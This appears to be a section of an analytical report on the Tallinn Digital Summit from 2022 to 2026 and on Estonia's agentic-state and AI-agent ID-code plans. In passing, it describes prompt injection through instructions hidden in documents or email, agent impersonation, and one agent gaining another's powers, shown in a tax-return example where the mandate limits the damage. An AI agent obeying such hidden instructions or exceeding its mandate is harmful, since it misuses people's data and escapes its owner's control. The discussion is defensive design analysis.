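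Arha, by then an adviser to the summit, wrote about the concept with Tiit Riisalo, Estonia's special envoy for trusted connectivity, and Karl-Gerhard Lille of the foreign ministry. In *Trusted Connectivity*, Arha, Lille and Riisalo (2022) extended it to trade and supply chains in general, including "friend-shoring", the practice of moving production to friendly countries. They thought it would be most valuable in Africa, Asia and the Americas, where they said governments preferred investment to lessons in democracy. The concept now covered almost any commerce between friendly states, so it was easy to support, but it was hard to say what would count as failing to follow it.

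The organisers later published "key takeaways" that repeated the two leaders' calls for closer cooperation and fewer dependencies (Tallinn Digital Summit's *Trusted connectivity from dependencies to balanced partnerships*). This was again a text from the host rather than a declaration.

### AI returns to the programme in 2023

The one-day 2023 summit, whose theme was Democracy and Technology, drew participants from over 70 countries. Chatbots and other generative AI, which produces text or images on request, had become popular since the previous summit. *A Tipping Point in the Tone of Tech Discussions?* (New America, 2023), a participant's account, identifies this and Ukraine's resistance as the two topics behind many of the conversations. Governments and companies were not always on opposite sides over whether to regulate AI quickly. Alex Karp, head of the American data analysis company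 Palantir, urged heavy investment in technology so that adversaries could not exploit the democracies' weaknesses. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's tech ambassador, asked how to build democracy and the rule of law into the systems themselves.

Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, promoted the AI Act in his speech, which he gave before the EU had adopted it. He said it would encourage innovation and give developers and users legal certainty. He also described a European "cyber shield", a network of centres that would use AI to help detect cyberattacks (Tallinn Digital Summit (2023)). The organisers' round-up mentions no declaration or conclusions.

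One of the last panels was about AI in policymaking and state governance. e-Estonia's *All eyes on AI at the Tallinn Digital Summit* describes the panel without giving a year, but refers to a one-day summit at the Tallinn Creative Hub. The 2022 and 2024 summits there both lasted two days, so the panel must have taken place in 2023. The speakers were Keith Strier, a vice-president of the chipmaker Nvidia; Benjamin Brake, a director general at the German digital ministry; and Elsa Pilichowski, the OECD's director for public governance. Florian Marcus of Proud Engineers, an Estonian IT company, moderated.

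They expected governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies. Brake attributed this to public scepticism, made worse by uncertainty about what the technology does. Pilichowski was more concerned about the consequences of mistakes. "Government is not a private company," she said, and failures could make citizens lose trust in it. Marcus cited Australia, which had repeatedly tried and failed to introduce an electronic identity card. He thought many politicians would be tempted to scrap an entire system after a hack, because people expected technology to be perfect. Strier saw the same attitude to driverless cars, whose accidents make the news although human drivers are involved in about 1.3 million deaths a year.

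Pilichowski reported that 73% of the countries reporting to her directorate had started using AI in their services. Many of the projects were pilots, however, and Strier called government use "extremely limited". Pilichowski wanted governments to have rules on data ethics and data management before they went further with AI, because it can produce biased decisions. She also wanted them to invest in gathering data on people who are less present online, such as pensioners. A system trained mostly on the records of people who use digital services may serve others badly.

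Brake suggested using the OECD's 2019 AI principles as a guide and doing more testing in sandboxes, much as the organisers had recommended small experiments in 2018. He would begin by automating decisions in standard cases so that officials could spend their time on complicated ones, because he thought Germany would not have enough staff to do otherwise. Standard cases are a sensible place to start, though a mistake in an automatic rule can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. Brake expected regulation to keep changing as AI developed, and said policymakers still had to discuss whether the proposed AI Act was the right approach.

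Strier was patient about regulation. He said that carmakers did not have to fit seat belts until about 80 years after the car was invented, and that no country had an AI strategy in 2017. The second claim is wrong, since the United States had published one in 2016. The first could also be an argument for regulating sooner, because people died in cars without seat belts throughout those decades. Pilichowski thought that citizens would demand AI in public services once they were used to it elsewhere, and found it "inconceivable" that governments could do without it.

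### A new organiser and the 2024 summit

Estonia's Government Office ran the earlier conferences. The Baltic Course named it as the organiser in 2019, alongside the economy ministry, and the venue's listing named it again in 2021. In July 2023 the organiser was still "the Estonian government", according to IFACCA's *Tallinn to host international digital summit* (2023). By November 2024, Siim Alatalu, a cybersecurity fellow at the ICDS think-tank, was the summit's associate director (Tallinn Digital Summit's *Future-Proofing Technology*). The ICDS therefore probably took over between the 2023 and 2024 editions.

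The handover seems to have changed little. The 2024 summit lasted two days instead of one, but so had the 2022 summit. Guests came from over 60 countries, compared with over 70 the year before. The format had changed more between 2019 and 2022, when keynote speeches and panels replaced the workshops for government delegations. Defence was prominent in 2024, which could reflect the think-tank's focus on defence, but the war in Ukraine could explain it just as well.

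The theme of the 2024 summit was Securing the Digital Tomorrow. *The Story of TDS 2024* (Tallinn Digital Summit, 2024) lists 16 panels on the agenda. Three had AI in the title and covered AI and ethics in defence technology, the security and regulation of AI, and AI on the battlefield. Trusted Connectivity had shrunk to one panel, on cross-border partnerships in digital security.

Harry Coker, the US National Cyber Director, spoke on the first day, two weeks after the American presidential election. His subject was "digital solidarity", the idea that countries which use technology responsibly are stronger when they work together. Nearly all the examples in *Remarks National Cyber Director Coker at Tallin Digital Summit* (Coker, 2024) were about cybersecurity. The United States had provided $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's systems after a large cyberattack, and had helped Albania after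 an Iranian one. It had also standardised three encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers, in a process that drew submissions from 25 countries. Estonia was about to take over from Germany as head of the Tallinn Mechanism, through which a group of governments gives Ukraine civilian cyber aid.

Coker mentioned AI once in his speech, together with quantum computing, as a technology that could bring growth but also new threats. He did not propose how to govern it. He praised the EU's data protection law as proof that global standards for privacy were possible, and said that the United States should not always take the lead. He did not mention the transatlantic differences over AI that speakers named in 2025.

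The Tallinn Digital Summit's account of its 2024 meeting lists Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, as a guest but does not report his remarks, so it does not show what the OECD argued about AI there. It also mentions no declaration or conclusions from that year. On the second day, Greg Wilson, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, discussed in his keynote the use of AI both by cybercriminals and against them (HaystackID's *From Cybercrime to Geopolitics* (2024)).

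## AI as the main subject again, 2025 and 2026

### The 2025 summit

AI was again the main subject of the Tallinn Digital Summit on 9 and 10 October 2025. The theme of secure and resilient AI covered the safe use of AI in government, schools and defence, and its use to protect against cyberattacks. The organisers' concept paper, *Collectively at the Crossroads* (2025), warned that criminals were exploiting AI faster than defenders could respond.

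They also started from the premise that "divergent visions" of technology and its governance had emerged across the transatlantic alliance. They did not say who disagreed about what, but pointed to recent meetings in Paris and Munich and at the World Economic Forum. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement in favour of open, safe and accessible AI, according to The Innovator's *Trustworthy AI* (2025). The United States refused to sign.

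The Tallinn Digital Summit had over 1,000 delegates and 56 stage sessions in three tracks. The Arraiolos Group of European presidents met in Tallinn at the same time, as did the ministers of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that Estonia chaired that year. These meetings probably helped the organisers attract senior guests such as Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the German president, who gave a greeting.

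Executives came from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and the French AI developer Mistral AI. The Tallinn Digital Summit's *Press practical information* (2025), an advance notice, also listed a speaker from Palantir. Most of these companies are American, and Europe's dependence on them was a planned topic. Estonia had experienced this dependence through AI Leap, a programme that brings AI tools into schools. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, presented the programme at the summit and invited other countries to join (The Baltic Times' *Kallas* (2025)). But a ministry adviser told The Innovator that Estonia had chosen chatbots from OpenAI and Google because there were no other options.

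### Speeches and the question of regulation

Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia aimed to be "among world leaders in AI". He argued largely on defence grounds, saying that the war in Ukraine had shown that the side that integrates technology faster has the advantage, and that AI could make up for Estonia's small size. He also said that adopting AI meant rethinking the structure of government, though Defense One's *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI* (2025) noted that he gave little detail. Oksana Ferchuk, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, gave the example of her ministry's procurement platform, which lets frontline units order equipment about as easily as from an online shop (CENL's *Tallinn Digital Summit 2025 Took Place at the National Library of Estonia* (2025)).

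Kaja Kallas, who had stepped down as prime minister to become the EU's foreign policy chief, discussed democracy with the CNN analyst Kimberly Dozier on the second day. The fullest account is ComplexDiscovery's *Kaja Kallas Warns of Democracy’s Algorithmic Drift at Tallinn Digital Summit* (2025), which its staff wrote with help from AI tools. Kallas objected that the boards of online platforms, rather than elected officials, decide which information spreads. She also worried that people who trust AI without questioning its sources will reason less well. Her main example was Moldova's recent election, for which the EU had sent cybersecurity teams. She cited more than 19,000 incidents of disinformation and the removal of over 100,000 TikTok accounts that were spreading the Kremlin's views. She wanted election observers to monitor the internet as well as polling stations.

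Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy and justice, introduced the European Democracy Shield, which Kallas welcomed as a step towards digital resilience. This must have been a preview, because the European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) only reached the Council on 12 November, a month after the summit.

Margus Tsahkna, the foreign minister, came closest to stating a position on AI governance. He said it should rest on international law, human rights and democracy, and that democratic nations should regulate AI together, with the private sector involved. He also wanted offences in cyberspace to carry punishments equivalent to those in the physical world (The Baltic Times' *Tsahkna* (2025)). He did not say how democracies should regulate AI together if they disagreed about the direction, as the organisers assumed they did.

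There is little sign that anyone at the summit debated this. Kallas joked that Brussels regulates, Silicon Valley innovates and Washington litigates. She complained that EU rules are enforced unevenly, because regulators often don't understand the technology well enough and platforms pay less attention to small countries. Estonian World's *Tallinn Digital Summit 2025* (2025) reports that speakers asked who is responsible when an algorithm errs and called transparency a democratic necessity, but it describes no disagreement between them over regulation. The organisers had promised confidential discussions as well as public ones, so participants may have argued in private. CENL reported one signing, of ELEVATE, an initiative that supports women's leadership in the digital field, and mentioned no declaration on AI.

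### The agentic state

Luukas Ilves, who had written the Lisbon Council's brief on AI safety for the 2018 summit, returned in 2025 with a plan for an agentic state, a government that uses AI agents throughout to deliver services and do administrative work. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps on someone's behalf. Ilves had since served as Estonia's chief information officer and was now advising Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

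Ilves and Manuel Kilian, who runs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, released their paper on the agentic state at the summit on 9 October. More than 20 people contributed, including Fedorov, Estonia's digital minister Liisa Pakosta, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. Luukas Ilves and his father Toomas, a former president of Estonia, had already presented the idea in May at a conference on digital government, in *What's next?* (Ilves and Ilves, 2025).

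The authors divide the agentic state into twelve layers. Six are kinds of government work that agents would change, which ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* (2025) describes roughly as follows:

| Work | Usual practice | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Citizens find their way between departments | Agents coordinate departments and anticipate needs |
| Internal workflows | Fixed steps that fail in unusual cases | Agents plan the steps and reason about exceptions |
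| Making policy and rules | Occasional rounds of legislation | Agents simulate rules and adjust them to results |
| Checking compliance | Periodic audits | Agents look for violations as they happen |
| Crisis response | Separate command centres | Linked agents detect threats and send help within seconds |
| Procurement | Officials follow a set process | Agents negotiate contracts within policy limits |

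The other six layers are what a government needs before it can do this safely: rules for governing agents, data protection, technical infrastructure, cybersecurity, flexible budgets and trained staff. For accountability, the paper recommends that agents keep cryptographic records of their actions, explain their decisions in a structured form and pass difficult cases to a human. It also describes new kinds of attack, in which someone could hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, impersonate an agent, or use one agent to gain the powers of another.

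Good records would let the government trace a mistake, which many paper bureaucracies cannot do, but they would not establish who is responsible for it. An AI agent could wrongly refuse a thousand benefit claims in an afternoon without an official considering any of them. If officials review only the cases the agent flags as uncertain, they will miss the errors it does not flag. The government would have to name a responsible official in advance and also check a sample of the unflagged cases.

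Rule-making is the hardest of the six areas to reconcile with democracy, because changing a statute is parliament's job. Ilves was cautious about it, telling a group of technology experts on the eve of the summit that governments could not yet hand a whole policy area to AI. An agent might process benefit claims, he said, but adjusting social policy would "require humans for a while". He was more confident about services, and expected people to get a business licence through an agent on their phone without visiting a website. He also thought "agentic buying" could fix public procurement, which he estimated at 10% of the world's GDP.

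Governments had built only parts of this. The authors' examples included Estonia's e-Justice portal, which classifies documents and routes them automatically, and Ukraine's digital assistant Diia.AI. Eight months later, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) still described agentic systems as "in their infancy" and Estonia's Bürokratt as an early vision of one. Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are adding a language model so that it can answer complicated questions by querying public databases, and they hope it will eventually coordinate different agencies' AI agents.

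Defense One asked several of the summit's participants whether the United States could follow Estonia, and they were not optimistic. One said that such a reform requires citizens to trust their government, and that Americans currently do not. Estonia had spent a quarter of a century building digital services before it introduced AI agents, so its experience is limited evidence of what would happen in a country that had to win the public's trust and introduce agents at the same time.

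### The plan for 2026 and what followed

The ninth summit, on 5 and 6 November 2026, made the agentic state, previously a workshop topic, its title theme: "How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?" In a concept paper published beforehand (Tallinn Digital Summit, 2026), the organisers argued that governments should build agentic states, that middle powers need influence over AI, and that autonomous weapons lack an adequate legal framework.

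The argument for an agentic state is that people should spend their time creating things instead of dealing with government offices. The organisers wanted such a state to be competitive, secure, democratically accountable and subject to the rule of law. They conceded that fewer than 5% of organisations worldwide had made substantial financial gains from AI. They attributed 70% of its impact to people and the workforce, so they wanted governments to retrain staff as well as buy software. The low figure could also be a reason to wait until it is clearer which uses produce financial gains. In a shorter text, the Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?* (2026), they wrote that Estonia "is not theorising about the agentic state" but building one. That is true only of the first parts, since much of Bürokratt is still a plan.

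The organisers used "middle powers" to mean democracies other than the AI superpowers. They argued that countries without influence over how AI is developed and governed would face risks to their economies, societies and political systems, and that leaders had to choose between adopting other countries' standards and building something of their own. Estonia had some means of organising other countries, since in 2026 it chaired both Digital Nations, a group of digitally advanced governments, and the Nordic-Baltic Eight. It wanted to make the Nordic and Baltic countries the world's most digitally integrated region by 2030. But the organisers also praised AI Leap, which puts the products of global AI companies into classrooms. A country can write its own rules for using a foreign model, and a group of countries might get better terms by buying together, but neither gives them much say over how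 the company trains its next model.

On weapons, the organisers wrote that states were already using autonomous munitions and AI-enabled targeting against one another, and that "no equivalent yet exists" to the Geneva Conventions for the agentic era. The conventions protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians whatever weapon a soldier uses, so an army that sends an autonomous drone is still bound by law. But no treaty deals with autonomy itself, for instance with how much control a human must keep over the choice of targets, and the organisers did not propose one. Estonia also had an interest in developing autonomous systems. In June a government advisory board had discussed Merepesa, a proposed test area in the Gulf of Finland and the wider Baltic for air, surface and underwater drones.

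All this comes from the organisers' plan, which does not show what speakers said in November. Susan Perry, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights at the American University of Paris, took part in a panel on the downsides for society of adopting AI. In an interview afterwards in the Russian-language business press (Деловые ведомости, *Ученая*, 2026), she argued that AI needs stricter supervision than the atomic bomb because even its creators do not understand much of how it works. She said governments should regulate its development very clearly and enforce the rules strictly.

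Not understanding how a technology works is a good reason for caution, and it distinguishes AI from the atomic bomb, whose effects physicists could predict. AI is harder to supervise, though, because code is easier to hide than a nuclear plant, as Ilves had argued in 2018. The nuclear comparison works better for training the largest models, which requires big data centres, than for the many ways people use a model afterwards.

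Perry placed great hopes in small countries and thought Estonia was in some respects ahead of the whole world. Such countries can take part in AI governance through the United Nations, for example. In April 2026, Perry and her colleague Claudia Roda contributed to a consultation for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador led (American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

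EU leaders debated AI in Dublin a week after the summit. Estonia's prime minister could have carried an argument from one meeting to the other, but the close dates don't show that this happened. In 2017, the link was visible in the European Council's text. Claiming a similar link for 2026 would require evidence from a text or speech in Dublin.

### Identity codes for AI agents

Estonia's most specific proposal for governing agents is an official ID code for software that acts on a person's behalf. Michal backed the idea on 16 June 2026 at an advisory board meeting of Eesti.ai, the national AI programme, according to his post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The government announced the plan the next day. It was meant to avoid giving an AI assistant access to all of a person's rights, services and data. The owner should be able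 to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

The international press treated this as a grant of legal rights to machines. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, replied that nobody was proposing legal personhood, and that the plan extended a system Estonians already use to act for one another. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, under which public registers, banks and pharmacies file their records. The code is not secret and is useless to a thief on its own, because people need an ID card or a phone with the right PINs to prove who they are.

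A second layer handles delegation. An accountant who files a company's taxes signs in as herself, and the tax authority's system looks up what the company has allowed her to do. This permission, called a mandate, links the grantor's code to the recipient's and specifies its scope and duration. Software has no code, so it cannot receive a mandate, and when it acts for someone, the system identifies only that person.

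In the design Ilves described in August, a person could request a linked code in the same format but from a separate series, probably beginning with 9. Suppose a man wants an agent to prepare his tax return. He would give the linked code a mandate, valid until the end of April, to read his income data and fill in the form but not to submit it. The agent would sign in under the linked code. The tax authority's system would check the mandate, let the agent fill in the form and refuse any attempt to submit it. Its log would record that the man's software had prepared the return and that he himself had signed it. If someone tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an email, the agent could misuse the income data but could not file a false return.

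In this example, the mandate and the system that enforces it provide the protection. The code only identifies whose software is acting. Ilves also wrote that the code would belong to a digital twin of the owner rather than to a particular agent, because one person may run dozens of agents and replace them often. That is convenient, but if ten agents share a code, the log shows that a machine acted without showing which one. Anyone investigating an error would need a further record for each agent.

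The draft law met opposition in October. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, had sent 11 pages of criticism. Cybernetica called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registration would not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign that was as strong as an ID card. Without this, he said, a user who gave broad powers to a poorly protected agent would create an easier way into the system than the existing one.

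Ansper's objection follows from Ilves's distinction between an address and a lock. A register of codes provides the addresses, and the dispute is about whether Estonia should open it before the locks are ready. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, defended the codes as a way for people to distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. By then the government had narrowed the plan so that, at first, companies could not register agents and each individual could register only one. The government would then assess how the system worked. Starting small limits the harm from a mistake but leaves out the businesses that were part of the June announcement.

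Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. Cabinet approval sends the bill to parliament but does not show that the government had met Cybernetica's objections.

The decision came six days after the summit ended, but officials had been working on the draft since at least October, and the government credited the proposal to the Eesti.ai board without mentioning the summit. The summit and the bill may be indirectly connected through the agentic state paper, which called for cryptographic identities for agents and which Estonia's digital minister had helped to write. But the paper's ideas predated its launch in Tallinn. The summit publicized them, and there is no evidence that it led to the bill.
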